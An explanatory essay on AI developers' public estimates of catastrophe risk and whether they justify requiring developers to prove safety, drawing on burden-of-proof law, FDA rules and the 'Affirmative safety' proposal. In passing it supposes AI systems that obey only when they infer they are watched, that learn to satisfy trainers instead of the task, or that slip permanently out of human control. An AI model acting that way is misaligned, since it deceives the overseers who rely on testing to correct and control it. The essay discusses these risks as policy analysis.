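# AI Developers' Own Catastrophe Estimates and the Case for Requiring Proof of Safety

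## The argument and the idea of a burden of proof

Several leaders of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems, and some of their senior researchers have said publicly that AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. By catastrophe they mean harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction, though they draw the line in different places. Some advocates of regulation think these warnings should change what the law demands of the companies. They argue that a developer should have to show that a new AI system is safe enough before going ahead, rather than a government having to prove that it is dangerous before stepping in.

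Policy researchers had been making this case for at least two years when it reached the general public in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI researchers startled the public with warnings about their own field. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), agreed with his warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. By that Friday the debate had caught "the attention of many non-experts", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Insiders informally call such an estimate p(doom) and had shared theirs with each other for years.

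Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes the comparison that best explains the public reaction. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells you before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Hubinger's warning was likewise about a later product. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he added that current models pose "low" risk and that he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, emerging as AI systems improve themselves. The comparison is imperfect because passengers can refuse to board the new aircraft, whereas nobody can opt out of human extinction.

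Axios also observed that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Makers of all three must already satisfy a regulator that their product is safe before it goes into use. Much of the shock, then, comes from people taking this rule for granted, and advocates want to extend it to AI.

### What a burden of proof decides

The rule is about the burden of proof, a term from the courtroom. Under the Black's Law Dictionary definition given in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, the burden of proof determines which side loses when a court has no evidence or can't work out the answer. Lawyers divide it into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence that a reasonable judge or jury could find in your favour. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, and the side that carries it loses if the evidence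 is evenly balanced.

A dispute over a boy's schooling shows how much can hang on that last point. In the Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district had drawn up for him. The administrative judge thought the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then said the burden belonged to the district. The same administrative judge went back to the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents.)

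Justice O'Connor cautioned in her majority opinion, though, that very few cases will be that evenly balanced. When there is plenty of evidence, the burden of persuasion seldom changes the result. But the evidence on AI catastrophe is thin in the way the dictionary definition describes, because nobody has observed the event and the systems that worry Hubinger most do not exist yet. Whichever side has to prove its case starts at a serious disadvantage, which is why both sides care so much about who bears the burden.

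American courts by default place the burden of proof on the party asking for relief, on the reasoning that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs should justify the change. Both sides can claim this principle, developers because a new safety rule would change the law, and advocates because training a far more capable system would change the world in which that law operates. The default doesn't settle which baseline to use, but it doesn't need to here, because the Supreme Court treats it as a fallback for statutes that don't assign the burden. A legislature can choose who carries the burden, so advocates of requiring proof of safety mostly address their argument to legislators.

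The parents in *Schaffer* also argued that, in fairness, a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the other side knows. The majority called this their most plausible argument. The Court accepted that schools had an advantage in information and expertise, but noted that the statute already gave parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation, in some cases at public expense. Outsiders who want to assess a frontier model have no such general right to see the developer's test results, so the argument from private knowledge is stronger for AI than it was for the Schaffers.

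The burden of proof determines who must persuade the court, and the standard of proof determines how thoroughly. Ordinary American civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Under this standard the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion", as the Supreme Court put it in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), quoting an earlier case. Courts demand more, such as "clear and convincing" evidence, when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases of unusual government coercion such as taking away someone's citizenship. In *E.M.D. Sales*, a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff fell outside the overtime rules. It lost in the trial court under the clear-and-convincing standard, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision under the preponderance standard. The employer had the burden of proof under both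 standards.

The wording of the question matters too, as Hubinger's estimate shows. At face value, that estimate is about 10%. A regulator who had to prove that AI will more likely than not cause extinction would fall far short. But a developer who had to prove, to the same standard, that AI will not cause extinction would succeed, because the chance of survival would be 90%. The result changes only when the question is about the risk itself, such as whether it is unreasonable or below a level that a regulator has fixed. A 10% risk, if the decision-maker believes it, then counts heavily against the developer whoever carries the burden. The burden affects the result when the decision-maker can't tell whether to believe 10%, 1%, or nothing at all.

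### One agency, two rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under both arrangements. A company that wants to sell a drug must first prove it safe and effective for its intended use. For dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, the burden falls on the FDA, which can remove a product as unsafe only by showing that it presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, the agency has no authority to approve supplements before they go on sale, manufacturers generally don't have to give it their safety evidence, and it often doesn't know when a new product appears.

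Ephedra, a plant stimulant sold in supplements, shows what proving a product unsafe can involve for a regulator. The FDA proposed limits in 1997, after several hundred reports of adverse effects. Critics said the science didn't support the proposed doses, and the agency withdrew part of its proposal in 2000. Several high-profile deaths led it to take up the issue again, and it banned the products in February 2004. The company Nutraceutical challenged the ban, and a federal district court in Utah ruled in its favour. The Tenth Circuit (2006), the appeals court above the district court, upheld the ban in August 2006. One of the two questions on appeal was whether the FDA had met its burden of proving an unreasonable risk even at 10 milligrams a day or less.

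Congress put the burden on the FDA because it considered the supplement ingredients already on the market in 1994 to be safe. It treated newer ones with more suspicion. A company that wants to sell a supplement with a new ingredient usually has to notify the FDA at least 75 days ahead and send the information from which it concluded that the product would be reasonably safe. The FDA doesn't approve the product, so in effect the company has a burden of production without the full burden of persuasion. A legislature could put the same limited burden on AI developers.

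### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety*, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), is the fullest early proposal to regulate AI developers like drug companies rather than supplement makers. The term means a proactive case, made by the developer, that its activities keep risks below acceptable levels. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set the acceptable level for each, and developers would supply the evidence. Wasil and colleagues want risk management to go beyond "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger", which is all a supplement-style rule requires.

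They group the technical evidence by where it comes from:

- Evidence from behaviour concerns what a model does under testing, including attempts by testers to provoke dangerous outputs. In one design a novice trains a system through feedback, and an expert then checks whether the system learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice.
- Evidence from a model's internals is supposed to catch what behaviour can't. Suppose two models give identical answers, but one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is paying attention. A developer would have to tell them apart by inspecting their internal workings.
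- Evidence from development concerns the training process, ideally with mathematical guarantees about what the resulting system can do.

Wasil and colleagues also include evidence about whether the organisation can protect its models from theft, whether its staff take safety seriously, and whether it can respond to an emergency. They acknowledged that little of the technical evidence existed in 2024. Research into model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. A strict version of the duty, applied that year, might have stopped frontier development altogether. Some supporters accept that result, while critics see it as a reason to reject the proposal.

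The proposal covers development as well as deployment, so a developer might have to prove safety before a model exists. A drug company, by contrast, proves its case before it sells the drug. If Hubinger is right that the danger comes from AI systems improving themselves, a check only before public release could come too late.

The paper is also an early example of the argument from insiders' warnings, though it isn't laid out in those terms. Wasil and colleagues begin with what experts and governments had already acknowledged. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and two of them had spoken of catastrophe in interviews. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries at a British summit on AI safety had accepted that the technology could do catastrophic harm.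 Wasil and colleagues then turn to other high-risk industries, where, they say, the burden of proof lies with the developer or manufacturer. They use the acknowledgements to establish that the risk is serious, and the comparison with other industries to establish the rule for dealing with it. Nothing in the paper suggests that an executive's warning shifts the burden on its own.

Wasil and colleagues also found a version of the principle in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until developers can manage them. But the framework is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk. They wanted a regulator with the power to review the evidence and decide.

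### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument that the September warnings made familiar has four premises:

1. Insiders at frontier developers publicly assign a substantial probability to catastrophe.
2. Their statements deserve weight as evidence about the size of the risk.
3. A risk of that size, once lawmakers credit it, justifies requiring a showing of safety before developers proceed.
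4. The duty falls on all frontier developers, including those whose leaders disagree with the warnings.

If all four premises hold, governments should require affirmative safety from every frontier developer. The conclusion could hold without the first two, since a lawmaker might be convinced of the risk by other evidence, such as a record of dangerous incidents. The insiders' statements add evidence that the companies would find awkward to dismiss.

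Each premise has its own critics. Those who dispute that insiders assign substantial probabilities say the numbers are too unclear or unreliable to count as probabilities of anything definite. Axios noted that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was harsher in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and otherwise resemble religious arguments.

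The usual objection to giving the statements weight is that they are hype, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach stock market listings, International Business Times reported.

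Other critics accept the risk but oppose requiring proof of safety. Believing a 10% estimate doesn't by itself commit anyone to a particular law. Someone who believes it can still prefer disclosure rules, liability after the fact or an international agreement, or think that a duty no developer can yet meet is effectively a ban.

Other developers never issued a warning. Their leaders may think the estimates are wildly wrong, and they can fairly ask why a rival's opinion of its own technology should create a legal duty for them.

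## What AI company leaders have said and what their numbers mean

The first premise is about what insiders have said, so anyone can check it against the record. Hubinger's 10% became the best-known figure in September 2026, but people at AI companies had been making similar statements since at least 2011. Few of them gave a number, and those who did were usually estimating the probability of different events.

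Two campaigning organisations have collected many of these statements. ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, keeps a dated list of quotations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, keeps a record organised by company. Both want stricter rules, which gives them a reason to pick each person's most alarming statements. Most of the wording in the table below comes from these two collections. Hubinger's post comes from CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and the 2025 answer by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Jacob Coxon's post comes from NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, and Paul Christiano's comes from the Axios report on the September debate.

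| Speaker and role at the time | Date and place | Words | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011, interview | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI exists |
| Sam Altman, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator | February 2015, blog post | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction, no number | None | Superhuman AI |
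| Altman, same role | July 2015, public remark | "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None | None |
| Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | January 2023, interview | "lights out for all of us" | The "bad case", no number | None | None |
| Leaders of several developers | May 2023, joint statement | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction, no number | None | None |
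| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | October 2023, *The Guardian* | "as seriously as other major global challenges" | "The risks of AI", no number | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023, interview | "somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent" | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None | None |
| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | April 2024, interview | "Until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it" | None | None | No proof of safety |
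| Geoffrey Hinton, not at a developer (left Google in 2023) | June 2024, public remark | "more than 50%" | "The existential threat" | None | None |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of xAI | 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | AI "goes bad" | None | None |
| Musk, same role | February 2025, interview | "only 20% chance of annihilation" | Annihilation | None | None |
| Musk, same role | March 2025, answering Senator Ted Cruz | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity | "5 to 10 years" | None |
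| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | June 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom), no number | None | Before humanity responds |
| Amodei, same role | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Things going "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025, interview | "Yes" | Superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind's existence | None | Superintelligence |
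| Jacob Coxon, not at a developer (had just left Anthropic) | September 2026, post on X | "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Extinction, no number | End of the decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Alignment Science Lead at Anthropic | 9 September 2026, post on X | ">10% within the next decade" | AI killing all humans | About September 2036 | None |
| Paul Christiano, newly on OpenAI's board | September 2026, written comment | "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" | Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without "more robust alignment" |

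### Leaders who warned without a number

The joint statement of May 2023 is the most widely signed but the least detailed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it as a single sentence that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute lists the signatories by company. Amodei signed from Anthropic, along with his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, all co-founders. Altman signed from OpenAI, along with co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo. Hassabis, Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim signed from Google DeepMind. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list but Musk isn't, although he had signed an earlier letter asking for a pause. Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, didn't sign.

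DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought them, how to reduce them and who should do it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed in good faith, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people still means eight million deaths on average. The signatures are good evidence that the heads of three leading developers considered extinction a real possibility, but a lawmaker cannot tell from them whether those people had 0.1% or 30% in mind.

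Altman's record is the longest, and its dates need the most care. He called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. That July, he talked about AI leading to the end of the world but promised "great companies" in the meantime, which sounds like a dark joke. The exact wording is uncertain. In ControlAI's version, AI will lead to the end of the world, while in the Future of Life Institute's version, it will "sort of" lead to it.

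The institute judges that he has since "tempered" his warnings, citing a 2025 blog post in which he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". But four months later, when an interviewer asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". In a November 2025 post, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that obviously nobody should deploy such systems without being able to robustly align and control them. This comes close to endorsing a duty to show safety, though OpenAI gave no probabilities.

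Suleyman went further in April 2024, when he said nobody should invent "it" until "we can prove unequivocally" that it is safe. ControlAI supplied the word "safe" in brackets and left out the question before the sentence, so readers can't tell whether he meant AI in general, superintelligence, or a specific ability such as self-improvement. Under any of these meanings, he was putting the burden of proof on the developer. He did so without giving a p(doom), which shows that insiders can support the argument's third premise without providing evidence for the first.

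On the podcast, Pichai argued that if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down, which he called a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem. He was therefore optimistic about the outcome, even though he called the underlying risk "pretty high". He was describing both the danger if nobody reacts and the danger after everyone has, and quoting him on only one makes him sound either as worried as Hubinger or complacent. A few months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

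### Extinction, collapse or a bad outcome

The people who gave numbers were estimating the chances of events of very different severity. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of every human. Amodei's 2023 estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which would include extinction but presumably also an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people. His range therefore sets an upper limit on his probability of extinction, which could be much lower. A person who gives 25% to a civilisational catastrophe might give 20% to extinction, or 1%.

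Amodei's 2025 estimate described an even vaguer event. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he really hated the term, then gave 25% and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. Those figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mixed or merely disappointing future. The estimate looks more like a way of conveying how worried he is than a careful division of the possibilities, especially since he also predicts that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs.

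In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that his forecast about jobs had always meant that he didn't know what would happen, but that this was "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He was speaking only about jobs, but it is probably roughly right to treat his p(doom) the same way, as accurate to within a factor of several.

Musk did the opposite, keeping roughly the same number while changing the event it described. In 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI going "bad", and in 2025 he gave roughly the same chance of "annihilation". Perhaps he thinks that any bad outcome would be an annihilating one. But in February 2026 he said that it would be foolish to assume there is any way for humans to keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he has said that in the long term AI will be in charge. He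 apparently expects humans to lose control permanently, yet still thinks that the outcome will most likely be good. Most people who worry about AI count permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, and by that definition his estimate would be far above 20%.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has two numbers for a different reason. Axios reports his estimate of extinction as 10 to 20%. In June 2024 he said that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. The higher number is his own judgment, and the lower one seems to be that judgment adjusted towards other people's. Neither is wrong, but a lawmaker who hears one figure from each of five experts can't tell which kind each one is. If all five have adjusted towards each other, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears.

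### By when

Of the leaders still at a developer, only Hubinger and Musk gave both a number and a date. The date lets a reader convert the estimate into a yearly risk, the form safety regulators often use.

If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% over ten years and the risk, r, is the same each year, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − r)^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives an annual risk of about 1.05%, close to the 1% you get by dividing by ten. A 1% risk each year sounds much less frightening than a 10% risk over a decade, though it is essentially the same estimate.

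The assumption of equal risk each year is almost certainly wrong here. Hubinger's worry is superintelligence, so he presumably puts very little of the danger in the first year. If the risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would have to be about 2.1% a year in the second period to reach the same 10% total. He also wrote "more than 10%", so his own figure could be 11% or 40%.

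Musk told Cruz that annihilation was 10 to 20% likely in five to ten years. His answer can fairly be read as either 10% in ten years, which is about 1% a year and matches Hubinger's lower bound, or 20% in five years, which is about 4.4% a year.

A probability of catastrophe can't be converted into a yearly risk unless it comes with a time period. If Amodei's 25% covers the years to 2030, the yearly risk is about 5.6%, assuming it is spread evenly from 2025. If it covers the years to 2100, the yearly risk is under 0.4%, roughly a fifteenth as much. A government might reasonably call an immediate halt in the first case and spend a few years designing a licensing system in the second. Surveys of AI researchers can include a date in the question, which conversations on conference stages rarely do.

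### The chance that anyone builds it

People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence rarely make clear whether they are assuming that someone will build a superintelligence or allowing for the possibility that nobody will.

The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if someone builds very powerful AI, and the chance that someone builds it by some date is 40%. The overall chance of catastrophe by that date is then 25% of 40%, or 10%, ignoring any harm from weaker systems. If the chance of building it is only 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%.

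Legg is the only insider whose statements supply both numbers needed to estimate the chance of extinction from human-level AI arriving soon. In 2011 he said he didn't know the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, but that it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%. In January 2025 he put the chance of human-level AI arriving within three years at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5% to 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by about 2028 and humans go extinct soon afterward. The statements are fourteen years apart, and Legg may well have changed his mind about the first, so the result should not be quoted as his view. It does show that accounting for uncertainty about the technology's arrival can halve a risk estimate.

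Hubinger gave a deadline but didn't make his estimate conditional on superintelligence being built, so his 10% should already include the chance that it doesn't arrive by 2036. If he thinks there is a 50% chance it arrives by then, and that nothing weaker could kill everyone, his estimate of the risk if it does arrive must be above 20%.

An insurer or a pension fund wants to know how likely a catastrophe is overall, but a regulator deciding whether to let a company build a system wants to know how likely a catastrophe is if the system is built. It would be odd to tell that regulator the risk is only 5% because the company will probably fail to build it. Multiplying by the chance of success makes insiders' warnings sound milder, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring companies to show that their systems are safe. It matters more to how urgently a legislature needs to create that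 requirement.

### Careful builders, careless builders and misuse

An estimate also depends on how well people will behave, and most of the numbers are least clear on this point. Christiano's comment is unusually clear about it. He led alignment work at OpenAI, which appointed him to its board and safety committee in the week of the September debate. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die as a result. He gave no percentage, but "I expect" normally means more likely than not. The comment doesn't include an estimate of how likely people are to get alignment right in time.

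Hubinger offered no such condition. But he added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to find one, so his estimate probably reflects considerable pessimism about finding one. A safety breakthrough next year would presumably lower it.

The warnings also seem to differ on who would do the harm. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both bad actors armed with powerful AI and systems that slip out of human control. Hubinger, who works on alignment, wrote that AI could kill everyone, and he seems to have meant through loss of control. Amodei's worries are broader and include cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people using AI. In a September 2026 CNN interview reported by NDTV, he also said that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the chance of disaster will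 become very high.

Part of Amodei's 25% probability of things going badly comes from the risk that authoritarian governments get powerful AI first. Requiring American companies to prove safety would do nothing to reduce that part, and in his view could increase it. He hasn't said how much of the 25% a safety rule would address, so advocates of regulation can't treat all of it as the danger that the rule is meant to prevent.

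### How the claims change in the retelling

Most people learned of these estimates through headlines, and journalists often added details that the estimates left out. When Axios reported Amodei's answer in 2025, it explained p(doom) as the probability that things "go south" with AI, and "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei had not mentioned the destruction of humanity or any deaths. Readers could easily conclude that the head of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at one in four, a stronger claim than he had made then or in 2023.

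Other outlets attached the 25% to different events. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* said he meant threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, but the list was the writer's own. Windows Central's title applied the figure to job losses, while its article described a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

Hubinger's sentence was more precise, but the L.A. Times still misreported it. The summary above its article gave the chance of AI wiping out humanity as more than 10% "this decade" and credited the estimate to Anthropic's researchers, not to Hubinger alone. The body of the article correctly quoted him as saying "within the next decade". The error probably came from merging his post with Coxon's, which warned about the end of the decade but gave no number. The error matters because a 10% chance by the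 end of 2030 works out at about 2.4% a year, more than twice the rate that Hubinger's deadline implies.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, reported Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10%. The article's summary also added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards". This makes the danger depend on carelessness, whereas Hubinger worried that nobody yet knows what the proper safeguards would be. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful, noting that the figure was his personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate.

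Amodei's remarks on CNN can be read as lowering his 2025 estimate or only explaining it, depending on how they are punctuated. He said that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they are an easy way to express things, and that he thinks there is some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high". NDTV prints a full stop between the two statements, so the second reads as a new and fairly reassuring estimate. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* prints a comma there, so the second may only describe what his old numbers were meant to express.

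Amodei doesn't appear to have lowered his estimate three months earlier. According to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he reaffirmed a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse" and added that Anthropic's actions reduce the risk more than they increase it. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, a 2026 newsletter piece, quotes him agreeing that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, and that 25% is too high. But the newsletter runs the exchange together as a single quotation, including a "That's right" that sounds like one person answering another, so the plane comparison may well have been the interviewer's.

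### Amodei's objection to the dice

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei had become unhappy with quoting a single number. He complained on CNN that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", and said it was more illuminating to think of two possible paths. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and could be even higher than 10% on the wrong one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) traced this view back to his first years in the field. Some people then imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed and random probability of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards.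 Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei conceded that nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero, but thought the right choices could make it very small.

He is right that a bare percentage conceals all this, but a percentage is compatible with the outcome depending on people's choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 2% on a careful path and 38% on a careless one, and that the two paths are equally likely. The overall estimate is then 20%. If new laws raised the chance of the careful path to 90%, the overall estimate would fall to 5.6%. Someone can therefore believe that choices matter and still give an honest p(doom), which is partly a forecast of which choices people will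 make. Amodei was partly expressing limited confidence in his own industry when he said 25%.

Amodei's objection is reasonable against people who quote his old figure as if it were a fixed property of the technology. It is much weaker against those who want to regulate. A duty to show safety makes sense only if developers' choices affect the risk. If the odds were fixed, evidence of careful work would be worthless, and a government could only allow development or forbid it. He proposes legislation of his own in the same essay, which suggests that he sees the connection too.

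His reframing leaves no current number to cite. An advocate who wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% would be citing an estimate he gave before saying that he no longer thinks it useful to talk that way.

### Which statements can carry the first premise

Hubinger's post supports the premise best. He named the event, gave a deadline and a minimum, wrote it himself, and held a senior safety job at a frontier developer at the time. Its main weakness is that it gives one employee's view.

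In his exchange with Cruz, Musk also gave an event, a range and a deadline, and he runs the company. But he was answering an offhand question about killer robots, and the top of his range is twice the bottom. Amodei's 2023 estimate is for a large enough event and comes from a chief executive, but it has no deadline. If the published summary is accurate, he still stood by it in June 2026. His better-known answer from 2025 is a weaker basis because "really, really badly" could describe almost anything.

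The statements by Altman, Hassabis, Pichai and Suleyman, and the 2023 declaration, give no probabilities, so they can't support a claim about how likely a catastrophe is. They do show that top leaders at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are concerned about extreme risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in 2024 that the companies think there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction, and Coxon claims that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private. Either may be right, but these are second-hand reports, not public estimates by the leaders themselves.

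The premise's remaining support is estimates of 10% or more from three people at two companies, Anthropic and xAI. "Insiders at some frontier developers" would be more accurate than the premise's "insiders at frontier developers".

Christiano's comment belongs beside them, even without a number, because he was describing the very situation that affirmative safety is meant to prevent.

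## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on

Hubinger's estimate specifies an event and a deadline, but it can still be a guess. Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised this objection in 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and they think nobody can justify putting the risk of extinction from AI at 10% instead of 0.01%. They do not object to assigning a probability to an event that can happen only once.

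### Why the usual ways of forecasting fail

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Nobody has such records for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. AI's own record wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's systems.

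When there are no past cases to count, a tested model can sometimes take their place. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much dust it would take to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it, and there is no comparable model of either.

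The remaining option is to trust people who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you wouldn't believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land next year. They also argue that a track record can't expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster scored better.

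That calculation assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. No tournament has anywhere near that many questions, so the conclusion still holds.

The same rule gives an infinite penalty for the opposite mistake, assigning 0% to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure do better to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor list this among several reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. Another is that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

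Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who are leading forecasting researchers, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing existential-risk forecasts that anyone could act on, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). Hinton told the BBC that an estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (*The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

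Narayanan and Kapoor do think that forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, are useful because people can check them. Narayanan has since helped write up a panel that collects such forecasts. Their 2025 follow-up, *AI as Normal Technology*, advised governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience instead of making drastic interventions on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control.

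### What systematic surveys have found

Lawmakers who doubt the estimates of a few insiders can look at surveys of larger groups. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. One question was how likely AI was to eventually lead to human extinction or a similarly "permanent and severe" loss of human power. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

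AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, the month of Hubinger's post, but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, had a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

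The low response rate is the main weakness, since worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about the future of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly addresses this by reporting that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page, so few people quit on seeing the word "extinction". But that figure excludes people who never opened the survey. In the worst case, where everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, the 51% would fall to about 4% of the people invited. The true share is presumably between the two. Employees of frontier developers are probably underrepresented too, because their companies publish less than they used to.

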